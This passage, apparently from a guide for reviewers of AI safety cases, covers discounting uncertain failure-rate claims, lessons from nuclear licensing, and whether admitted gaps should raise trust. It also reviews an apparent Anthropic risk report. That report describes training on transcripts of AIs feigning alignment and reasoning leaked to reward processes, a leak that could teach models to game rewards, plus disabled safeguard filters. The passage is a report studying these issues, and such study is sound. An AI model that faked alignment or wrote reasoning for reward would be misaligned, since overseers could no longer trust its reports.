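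Developers should decide what they will do if a test can't rule out an ability before they see the results. Anthropic's rule-out score was 0.6, and when Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, the survey became the main evidence. A reviewer can't tell from the report whether Anthropic would have turned to another kind of evidence if the survey had also gone badly. A rule written in advance could have required precautions for any score above 0.6 until a harder test gave a lower limit.

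The developer of the office agent has no evidence about whether the agent can break into computer networks. The developer could start by giving beginners' hacking exercises to a version of the agent that does not refuse and has the usual tools. If the agent fails them all after a serious attempt to elicit the ability, the developer can reasonably assume that this version lacks it. If the agent solves most of them, the developer needs to run harder exercises and should restrict the agent's network access until those results are available.

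## How large a discount to apply

A reviewer who has traced a claim to its assumptions still has to decide how much to weaken it. Suppose the agent's developer claims a serious failure rate below 1 in 100,000. After studying the evidence, the reviewer is 99% confident that the claim is true. For planning, the reviewer needs a single failure rate that accounts for the 1% chance that the claim is false.

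### The conservative bound

Call the claimed limit y and the doubt x. The reviewer believes only that the failure rate is at or below y with probability 1 − x. In the worst case that fits this belief, the rate is exactly y if the claim is true, and the agent fails every time if it is false. The probability that the next task fails is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With y = 0.00001 and x = 0.01, this is about 0.01. So the reviewer, who is 99% confident in a figure of 1 in 100,000, can justify claiming only 1 in 100, which is a thousand times weaker.

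Bishop and colleagues published this result in 2011 to examine a common habit among engineers. An engineer who is 99% confident that the chance of failure is below 1 in 100,000 may treat a limit of 1 in 1,000 as certain, thinking this is cautious enough. Under the formula, the limit treated as certain can never be smaller than the engineer's doubt, which here is 1 in 100. To justify 1 in 1,000, the engineer would need, for example, 99.91% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000.

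In the worst case the bound allows, there is a 99% chance that the agent hardly ever fails and a 1% chance that it always fails, so the bound does not predict that one task in a hundred will fail. A single task would show which is true, but the reviewer has to decide before seeing it.

### What a back-up claim adds

Few systems that pass their tests would fail every time. If the reviewer is certain that the agent's failure rate is no worse than some figure b, even if the main claim is false, the bound becomes

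(1 − x) × y + x × b

With b = 1 in 100, the bound is 0.0000099 + 0.0001, or about 1.1 in 10,000. The back-up claim is a thousand times weaker than the main one, yet it lowers the bound by a factor of about 90. The table shows the effect of further improvements.

| What the reviewer can defend | Bound for the next task |
|---|---|
| 99% confidence in 1 in 100,000, no back-up | 1 in 100 |
| The same, with a certain back-up of 1 in 100 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
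| Main claim strengthened to 1 in 10 million | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| Instead, confidence raised to 99.9% | 2 in 100,000 |
| Instead, back-up strengthened to 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 100,000 |

Making the main claim a hundred times stronger barely changes the bound. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) makes this point about the early operation of any new system. The developer would do better to look for evidence of the back-up, which safety analyses often already contain, according to Strigini (2025) in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. Such evidence would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right.

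A back-up claim has to remain true even if the main claim turns out to be false. If the main claim fails because the test tasks were too easy, a weaker limit from the same tests may fail too. For payments, a better back-up would be to have a person approve each one. If that person catches 49 of every 50 mistakes, even an agent that gets half its payments wrong will complete only 1 wrong payment for every 100 it attempts. The developer would need to test how many mistakes the person catches, but that test does not depend on the agent's record.

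A developer can also offer several back-up claims in a chain. Suppose that, if the main claim is false, the reviewer is 90% confident in a bound of 1 in 1,000 and certain of a bound of 1 in 100. The overall bound is then about 1 in 35,000, roughly four times better than with the 1 in 100 back-up alone.

### How clean operation lowers the bound

Strigini gives the example of a newly certified airliner. Suppose 90% of new models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, as their makers claimed, but the other 10% prove much worse, at 1 flight in 100. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model accepts a risk of about

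0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

This is ten thousand times the certified figure, almost all of it from the 10% of models with false claims.

Each clean flight then makes it less likely that this model is one of the bad ones. It also makes the worst accident rates hard to believe, so the least favourable rate that a cautious assessor must consider goes down. For small failure rates and doubts of up to about 20%, the method from 2011 gives a bound after n clean flights of roughly

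y + 0.4x/n

once n is large enough for the clean record to count for more than the back-up. The table applies the full method to the airliner, taking 1 in 100 as an upper limit on how bad a bad model can be.

| Clean flights | Bound for the next flight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 7 million |

The bound never falls below the original claim of 1 in 10 million, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this too cautious after a very long clean record. The bound can go lower if the assessor gives even a small probability to the system having no faults.

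The back-up matters only at the beginning, because after a few hundred clean flights a failure rate of 1 in 100 is implausible anyway. The discount can still matter for an AI agent that handles a billion tasks a year, because a task counts as clean only if somebody has checked it and would have recognised a failure. If staff check 200 randomly chosen tasks a week, n grows by 200 a week, however many tasks the agent completes. A new version of the agent resets n to zero unless the developer can show continuity with the old one.

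Clean test tasks also count towards n if they represent real use, but only once. If the reviewer's 99% confidence came partly from the 3,000 clean tasks, the reviewer cannot use them again to lower the bound.

### Sizewell B

The British nuclear industry had to decide how far to discount a claim about software when it built the Sizewell B reactor. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, describes the reactor's two protection systems. A computer-based primary system would guard against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would guard against the more likely ones.

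In October 1991, a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate wanted a robust demonstration of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production.

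As described earlier, experts could not agree that the evidence supported the required rate of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, so regulators accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000. Tests run after licensing supported that weaker claim. The dispute was about confidence, so the original claim could fail without anyone showing that the system was worse than required. The plant could still meet its target, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the simpler secondary system.

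The decision turned out well, but the reasoning behind it was less clear. Bishop and colleagues report that, at one stage, people seemed to argue that they were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. That would have required 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000, the figure the experts disagreed about. It was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. A government study group later discussed whether operators should have to be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", to match the UK principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, but nobody had adopted the idea by 2011.

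Representative tests before licensing could have filled much of the gap. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the system fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands needs only about 44 clean demands to bring the upper bound on the chance that the next demand fails below 1 in 1,000. One who starts with 50% confidence needs about 310. These numbers are far smaller than the 4,602 in the earlier example because the assessor starts with other evidence. The result is also weaker, since it does not give 99% confidence in the system's failure rate.

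The same problem arose with the UK EPR, a later reactor design from EDF and AREVA. The companies claimed failure rates of 1 in 100,000 for one computer-based platform and 1 in 10,000 for another. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) calls these claims "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The companies could not simply claim higher failure rates, because the estimated risk from the plant would then have come close to the regulator's limits or exceeded them.

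The companies eventually reduced their claims to one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100, and added a third protection system that doesn't use computers, with a claim of one in 1,000. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all of them fail on the same demand is 1 in a billion both before and after the change, but the new claims are easier to defend. That figure still depends on independence, so ONR required evidence that the systems were sufficiently different. An analysis found that the two computer platforms shared hardware and software components, and the companies proposed changes to remove the shared components.

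### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

The same reasoning applies to a calculated risk with no test record behind it. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A a sound argument and ¬A an unsound one. Then

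P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the total risk is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported risk of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

The formula resembles the one for a back-up claim, with P(X | ¬A) in place of b. But the doubt in the conservative bound is the probability that the claim is false, while P(¬A) is the probability that the argument is unsound. A reviewer should not substitute one for the other, because an unsound argument can still reach a true conclusion.

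The chance that a safety argument contains a mistake can be far larger than the risk it estimates, as one of the authors' examples shows. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists estimated the risk that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. With 1 chance in 10,000 of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* had already described even a one-in-a-million chance of error as "far from negligible" given the size of the possible loss.

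The analysis was in fact flawed, because it treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety. Any observers would find that their own planet and star had survived, even if such disasters were common. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original, so the safety report's conclusion was apparently true despite its unsound argument.

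Ord and colleagues divide possible mistakes into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain an error. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the theory, but their model neglected a reaction that produced much of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A reviewer of an AI safety case can use the same division. For example, the rule of three may be the right theory and the calculation correct, but the mix of tasks in the test may be a poor model of real use.

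Engineers also make claims that depend mostly on argument. Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don't see* (2026) describes how its staff assess events that should happen once in a billion flight-hours, although all 737s combined have flown only about 482 million. One assessment document was 15,000 pages long. Such work finds many problems, but a long analysis also gives engineers many chances to make a mistake. Bishop and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a system whose approved safety claim proved badly wrong in operation.

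The AI safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for the probability of a catastrophe. If a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the case's conclusion is false, they can accept that the limit is met only if they also believe that the probability of a catastrophe would be below about 1 in 100,000 per year if the conclusion were false. A safety case that gives no evidence about this second probability has not supported its main figure.

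Independent arguments can reduce the remaining risk, because if one fails, another may still hold. A later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes argued that they would decay. If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced similar black holes that became trapped in dense stars. Even if both arguments failed, the long observed lives of such stars limited how fast the black holes could grow.

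### Objections to the numbers

Bishop and colleagues write that the bound is too conservative for practical use when it rests only on an assessor's initial beliefs. This is mainly because it assumes that a false claim means certain failure, an assumption that a credible back-up or a modest clean record removes. According to the 2024 paper, real claims that prove false also seem usually not to be very dangerously wrong. But even at its harshest, the bound is useful because it shows how little a claim supports when nobody has asked what happens if it is false. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) adds that evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve the early bound.

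A reviewer has to guess how much doubt to hold about a new safety case, because nobody can measure whether it should be 1% or 5%. Leaving the doubt out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly a worse one. Many practitioners object that invented numbers are worse than none. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, quotes the advice "don't make up numbers!" and rejects it.

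The best basis for choosing a level of doubt is a record of how often similar claims have been wrong. Bishop and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators study this, and have themselves been analysing airworthiness directives, which order repairs to aircraft already in service. A reviewer of AI claims could go through a developer's earlier system cards and list the specific safety claims that later evidence could have tested. If 2 out of 20 proved false, 10% is a reasonable starting point for the doubt about the next claim. The sample is small, the developer may have improved, and the new claim may be harder to support, so the reviewer should try several values. With a main claim of 1 in 100,000 and a back-up of 1 in 100, doubts of 1% and 10% give bounds of about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 1,000. If both bounds lead to the same decision, the reviewer doesn't need a more precise estimate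 of the doubt.

The true risk may also be lower than the claim, as Ord and colleagues accept for ordinary probabilities. But when a report gives a risk of one in a billion, there is very little room below that figure and a great deal above it, so allowing for error is much more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it. Ord and colleagues also apply this argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that reviewers should take reported risks at face value, a reported one in a billion would become about one in 10 million.

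The main practical danger is that reviewers discount for the same problem twice. A limit from the rule of three at 95% confidence already allows for luck in a limited sample, but not for false assumptions about the tests. Suppose the agent's 3,000 clean tasks support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the reviewer is willing to treat the 95% as a probability. If the reviewer also thinks there is a 10% chance that an assumption is false, independently of sampling luck, the total doubt is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. With a back-up limit of 1 in 50, the overall bound is about 1 in 270. If the reviewer has already reduced the 3,000 tasks to 1,710 to allow for evaluation awareness, including it in the 10% as well would count it twice.

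Nuclear regulators avoid some of this confusion by labelling their figures with a confidence level. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) calls for figures with 95% to 99% confidence when inspectors judge a protection system. It allows best estimates, at 50% confidence, in the risk analysis for a whole plant, because adding up cautious figures for many parts could give an unrealistic total. An AI developer should likewise state whether a failure rate is a best estimate or an upper limit, and which doubts it already covers.

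### Discount, narrow, add a margin or refuse

A numerical discount is one of four ways to respond to a claim that goes beyond its evidence.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a numerical discount | The reviewer can give a defensible range for the doubt and has evidence for a back-up | The answer may look more precise than the judgement behind it |
| Narrow the claim | The evidence is good for some uses, users or periods and poor for others | The developer must be able to keep the system within the narrower limits |
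| Demand a margin | The error is measurable and has a plausible maximum | Offers little protection against an error of an unexpected kind |
| Refuse the claim | There is no credible back-up and the possible harm is severe | Delays a system that may be safe |

Barrett and colleagues describe the choice between making a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker one with more. "This model poses no cyber risk" is false if there is any risk at all, so it is harder to support than a claim that harm above a stated size has at most a stated probability. Restricting the system or its uses can help more than raising the stated size or probability, because it may remove the assumption that caused the doubt. For example, if the test payments were all small domestic bills, the developer can block other payments and limit its claim to small domestic bills.

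A margin is appropriate when reviewers know roughly how much a measurement misses. If a judge catches between 80% and 90% of planted failures, the reviewer can assume 80% and raise the upper bound on the failure rate by a quarter. This works only if the planted failures are like the real ones.

ONR caps some reliability claims in advance. Under its guidance, the best justifiable claim for any single computer-based safety system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Without a sufficiently robust justification, the claim should be no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands. ONR also warns inspectors to be wary of operators who combine several weak safety measures to claim high reliability, because the software in them may fail for the same reason. The combined claim for such measures should normally be no better than about 1 failure in 10 demands. Caps ignore differences between systems, so a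 very good system gets no credit for exceeding its cap. But reviewers don't have to argue about the size of a doubt that nobody can measure.

AI has no agreed caps of this kind, so a reviewer has to choose a response for each part of a claim. For the agent's routine office work, the reviewer could apply a numerical discount and lower it as staff check more real tasks. For payments, the developer could narrow the claim to small domestic bills that a person approves. The reviewer should refuse the claim that the agent cannot break into computer networks until somebody has tested that ability. Applying a percentage discount to a claim with no evidence would make it look as if the claim had some support.

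## Whether admitting gaps should raise trust

Suppose the developer of the office agent publishes a correction saying that the program that judged the 3,000 test tasks read only the agent's final messages. The program therefore could not have detected it if the agent had deleted the wrong file. A reviewer now has to reconsider trust in the developer separately from confidence in the agent, because the correction can raise trust in the developer while lowering confidence in the agent.

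Say the reviewer initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be candid or guarded. A candid developer would publish a flaw like this 80% of the time and a guarded one 20% of the time, and both are equally likely to have such a flaw. After the correction, the probability that the developer is candid is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

The reviewer had also allowed a 20% chance that the tests contained a serious flaw. With sound tests, they would be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and with flawed tests 70%. Their confidence before the correction was therefore

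0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

After the developer admits the flaw in its test, the reviewer's trust in the developer rises from 50% to 80%, but their confidence in the agent falls from 90% to 70%. The extra trust doesn't restore the lost confidence, because honestly reporting a broken test doesn't fix it. The trust does help with claims the reviewer can't check. For example, when a report mentions no flaws, the reviewer should be about 94% confident in the agent if they are certain the developer is candid, but only 91% if they are certain it is guarded.

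The gain in trust also depends on whether the developer had a choice. If a journalist had already found the flaw, even a guarded developer might admit it 70% of the time, so an admission would raise the probability that the developer is candid only from 50% to 53%.

### Warranted trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that we should aim to place trust well, not just to have more of it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define warranted trust along similar lines. In their account, a person trusts an AI model to keep a particular "contract", or behaviour the person expects, such as making correct diagnoses. The model is trustworthy if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does.

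Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. A company with a large budget may well produce both a good interface and a good model, so the user may never be let down. But the trust is still unwarranted, because the user would have trusted a bad model with the same interface just as much. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring how much trust is warranted by recording how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and recording their trust again. A larger change means that more of their trust was warranted.

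The definition was made for AI models, but a reviewer can apply it to developers too. The agent's contract is to do office work without serious damage, and the developer's is to report what it finds. To judge whether a passage in a system card deserves trust, the reviewer can ask whether it would have been different if the tests had gone worse. A warning that evaluations may not capture every risk could appear whatever the results, so it gives no reason to trust the developer more. The correction about the judge does give a reason, because a developer that hid its mistakes would probably not have published it.

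### When silence is suspicious

Economists have an argument for treating silence as bad news. Suppose five developers test their agents and find 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 serious failures in 1,000 tasks. Readers know that each developer has a result, and anyone can easily check a published one. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average of 3 for everyone, so the developers with 1 and 2 failures gain by publishing. The average among the silent developers is then 4, so the one with 3 publishes, and after that the one with 4. Only the developer with 5 failures stays silent, so readers can infer its result. Economists call this unravelling.

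The argument fails if readers can't tell whether a developer has run tests. For example, there might be five more developers that ran no tests and whose agents have the same range of failure rates. If the developers with 4 and 5 failures now stay silent, the silent group has seven members and an average of about 3.4 failures. Both developers are above that average, so neither would gain by publishing, and readers can't distinguish them from the developers that never tested.

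It also fails if publishing would do harm, for instance by helping attackers or bringing lawsuits. If nobody can check a published result, a bad developer can report a good one. And a developer loses nothing by staying silent if readers don't notice.

Several of these conditions often fail in AI, so a reviewer should not treat every omission as concealment. A reviewer can learn more by asking the developer directly whether it looked for a particular problem and what it found, since a refusal to answer is more informative than an omission. Reviewers should also be careful about punishing disclosure, because a developer that loses more by reporting a flaw than by never finding it has a reason to stop looking.

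### How people respond to admitted uncertainty

Experiments with the public show how people respond to admissions of gaps, not necessarily how they should respond. None of the studies below involved an AI company, and a professional reviewer may react differently from a newspaper reader.

The closest match to the Bayesian example comes from vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance also lowered acceptance, but it reduced trust and encouraged conspiracy theories. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, the research used preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American.

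A confident claim can lose more trust than an uncertain one if later evidence contradicts it. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, gave 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, then gave them conflicting information. Those who read the confident version lost more trust in the government, and their willingness to be vaccinated fell further, by about a third of a standard deviation.

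The wording of the uncertainty also affects trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

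| Version of the text | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. When the researchers combined their four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. A range had no detectable effect on trust in the source, while a verbal warning lowered it by 0.21. The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% made the figure seem less certain but did not detectably change trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

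These results suggest that AI developers who can honestly give a range would lose little trust by doing so. But the range alone may not tell readers enough. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and people did not find the number noticeably more or less uncertain. A developer should therefore also explain what the range means for the decision, for example that the system would be safe enough at one end but not at the other.

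Admitting uncertainty doesn't always preserve trust. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which some people read a text emphasising that a link between vaccines and a suspected harm could not be ruled out, despite broad scientific consensus on the question. They rated vaccines as riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated. According to LISAvienna, the text also reduced their trust in the CDC, the US public health agency. A developer can likewise mislead readers by describing a remote possibility and a known defect in the same cautious words.

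An honest admission may also fail to outweigh doubts about competence. In work by Johnson and Slovic, which van der Bles and colleagues cite, some people took an agency's stated uncertainty as a sign of honesty but still worried about its competence. That worry is reasonable if the admission reveals a careless mistake.

### Disclosures that made advice worse

Admitting a conflict of interest is a different kind of disclosure. Readers learn that the adviser has a reason to mislead them, but not how wrong the advice is. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that such disclosures can do harm. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes the task they used, in which advisers gave other people estimates of the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers stood to gain if the people they advised guessed too high, and in some cases those people knew it.

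People discounted the biased advice, but not by enough, and the advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed their interest. If disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 to an estimate that was already too high, and the listener subtracts only $2, the listener ends up $2 further from the truth than without the disclosure. In a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain and colleagues studied two explanations for the added exaggeration. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel entitled to exaggerate because they have given fair warning.

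Other laboratory experiments had better results, and some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms can prevent the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the better results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure worked best when the experiment made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose.

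Evidence from American medicine is mixed as well. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of branded and generic drugs. A federal law hardly changed average payments from drug companies to doctors, but fewer doctors received larger sums. Disclosure seems to have changed the behaviour of doctors with little at stake. In states that required companies to publish their payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had accepted more received more.

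People who write safety cases could react like the advisers. After writing several pages of limitations, they may feel entitled to a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports. No experiment here shows this happening at AI companies, but a reviewer can look for it by checking whether the limitations affected the conclusion.

### The August 2026 rating change and the filter gap

Anthropic's risk report of August 14, 2026, which covers the period up to July 15, contains several kinds of admissions. In February, the company had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low". In the August report, it raised the rating to "low", citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests described earlier.

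According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty about them. This resembles the discount in the previous section, since greater doubt can raise the overall risk even if the main estimate stays the same. But Anthropic did not quantify the change, so a reader can't tell whether its doubt went from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 20%.

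The Next Web considers another admission more serious. Anthropic uses filters to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted them, but Anthropic says many of these companies could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker it worries about. The same error turned off the logging that would have flagged the traffic to reviewers.

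Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers so the company can fix the problem. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmful and legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

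The review is useful but limited evidence. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 30 transcripts is compatible with misuse in up to about 38 of the 378 from red-teaming. The larger uncertainty is how much the search missed. Staff would not have seen a dangerous conversation that Claude Sonnet 5 failed to recognise, and The Next Web's account gives no figure for how many known cases the search could find.

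Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. It acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and changed that report's rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types from very low to low. As far as the record shows, Anthropic left the gap out in February because it was unaware of it, not to conceal it. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the rating change a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

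The August report also describes a second failure involving contractors. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had been using its models without permission for several weeks. For about two weeks of that time, they had access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own checks had not found it.

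### Readings of the August report

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's report a "moderately positive update" on the company, provided that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that Anthropic would choose to reveal all of these. But he found the arguments for the models' safety "anti-reassuring". He had expected stronger ones, and if these were the best Anthropic had, the risk was probably higher than he had thought. He would be inclined to call it "medium".

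His reaction also shows why readers respond so differently to the same disclosure. In the example at the start of this section, a reviewer who had expected a 20% chance of a flaw lost 20 points of confidence. One who had expected a 90% chance would have started at 72.5% confidence and lost only 2.5 points. Someone who assumed Anthropic's filters were always running should revise their opinion far more than someone who already expected errors like this.

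Mowshowitz also finds a logical problem in the misalignment rating. One of the eight claims behind it is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The total risk can't be lower than any of its parts, so the arguments could not have supported "very low" overall. This seems right if Anthropic uses "low" in the same sense in both places, though it's hard to be sure without numbers.

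Others give Anthropic less credit. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, questioned the company about the cybersecurity incidents. In a follow-up letter, his office notes that one incident from April went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. As in the journalist example, a disclosure prompted by a competitor is weaker evidence of candour than an unprompted one. Anthropic seems to deserve more credit for revealing the filter gap, because no outside disclosure appears to have forced it to do so.

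Anthropic also changed one of its biological risk thresholds in the same period. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new kinds of weapon, while the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may significantly help people trying to make such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reader who noticed only the report's candor could miss it.

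Anthropic also published criticism of the report by its own model. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked whether a draft misrepresented or omitted anything. In 24 minutes, the model produced a review that began by noting its conflict of interest and called the section it had reviewed candid. The review also said that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. The criticisms are more useful than the praise, because readers can't tell how much to discount the praise for the conflict of interest.

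Comparing companies is harder still. The Next Web writes that no competitor has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards, so a reader who ranked developers by the fewest admitted failures would put Anthropic below companies that may not have looked for any. Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. If they do, the disclosure will have reduced risk even if no one trusts Anthropic more.

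### Tests of a useful disclosure

Some admissions only make the developer look modest, but a useful one helps readers judge the system by giving the size and direction of the gap. In a good example from the August report, Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed some models' written reasoning to the process that rewards them in training. A model may then learn to write reasoning that earns a reward instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. Anthropic estimated that the exposure affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Mythos 5 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. It added that it had found more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

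Readers can see from these figures which model's reasoning deserves the least weight as evidence, and that the true percentages may be higher. By contrast, Anthropic says that similar unknown problems are now more likely, but not how much more likely. No one may be able to honestly say more than that about unknown problems, but a developer can still work out what would follow if, for example, there were one more gap as large as the last.

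The developer should also say what would change its conclusion. Mowshowitz criticises a passage in which Anthropic says it could reduce one kind of risk and would invest the necessary resources "if required". He wants to know when the investment would be required and what Anthropic would then do. Without an answer, the company can decide after each new finding that the investment is not required yet.

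Someone other than the developer should be able to check the disclosure. The figures about the filter gap are specific enough to be proved wrong, which makes them better than a general assurance. An outside body could go further by searching a sample of the same transcripts with a different model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the report.

Finally, an admitted gap should affect the rating or how people use the system, unless the developer can show that it is too small to matter. During the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a bug caused Anthropic to train the model on examples of bad behaviour that the model was only supposed to learn to report. Anthropic found that fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but still restarted training from before the mistake. It handled another problem less well. It had trained models on transcripts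 of AI systems pretending to be aligned, and later found that it had done so again because its filters had been misconfigured for several model generations. Mowshowitz quotes Aaron Scher, who praised Anthropic for publishing this but called it "not the kind of organizational competence that survives superintelligence".

A company can also change a rating without changing what it does. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" without broadly slowing development, so a reviewer should ask what it does now that it did not do before. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged.

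The table applies these tests to the correction from the agent's developer, on the assumption that the developer has since tested the judge by planting 50 failures in the logs, 20 of which involved damaged or deleted files.

| Test | Weak disclosure | Useful disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Size and direction | "Our judge may have missed some failures." | "The judge missed all 20 planted file errors, so our 3,000 tasks put no limit on how often the agent damages files." |
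| What would change the conclusion | "We will continue to monitor this." | "If people rechecking 500 tasks find one wrongly deleted file, we will withdraw the agent." |
| Outside checking | "We have reviewed our logs carefully." | "Reviewers can rerun the judge on the 50 planted failures and on a random sample of the logs." |
| Effect on the rating or use | "This does not affect our overall assessment." | "We have withdrawn our claim about files and turned off file deletion until a better judge passes the same test." |

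## How to write the verdict and when it lapses

Whoever decides on a release needs a verdict from the reviewer as well as a list of weaknesses. The reviewer can accept the developer's claim, accept it for a limited period or amount of use, reject it, or accept a narrower claim. Rejecting a claim means the evidence doesn't support it, not that the system is dangerous.

Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies up business files. The company claims that the agent will make at most 1 error per 100,000 tasks that leaves a customer's data unrecoverable. It expects the agent to do 10 million tasks a year, so the claim allows up to 100 such errors a year. The agent has made none in 30,000 tests.

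### From 30,000 clean tests to a decision

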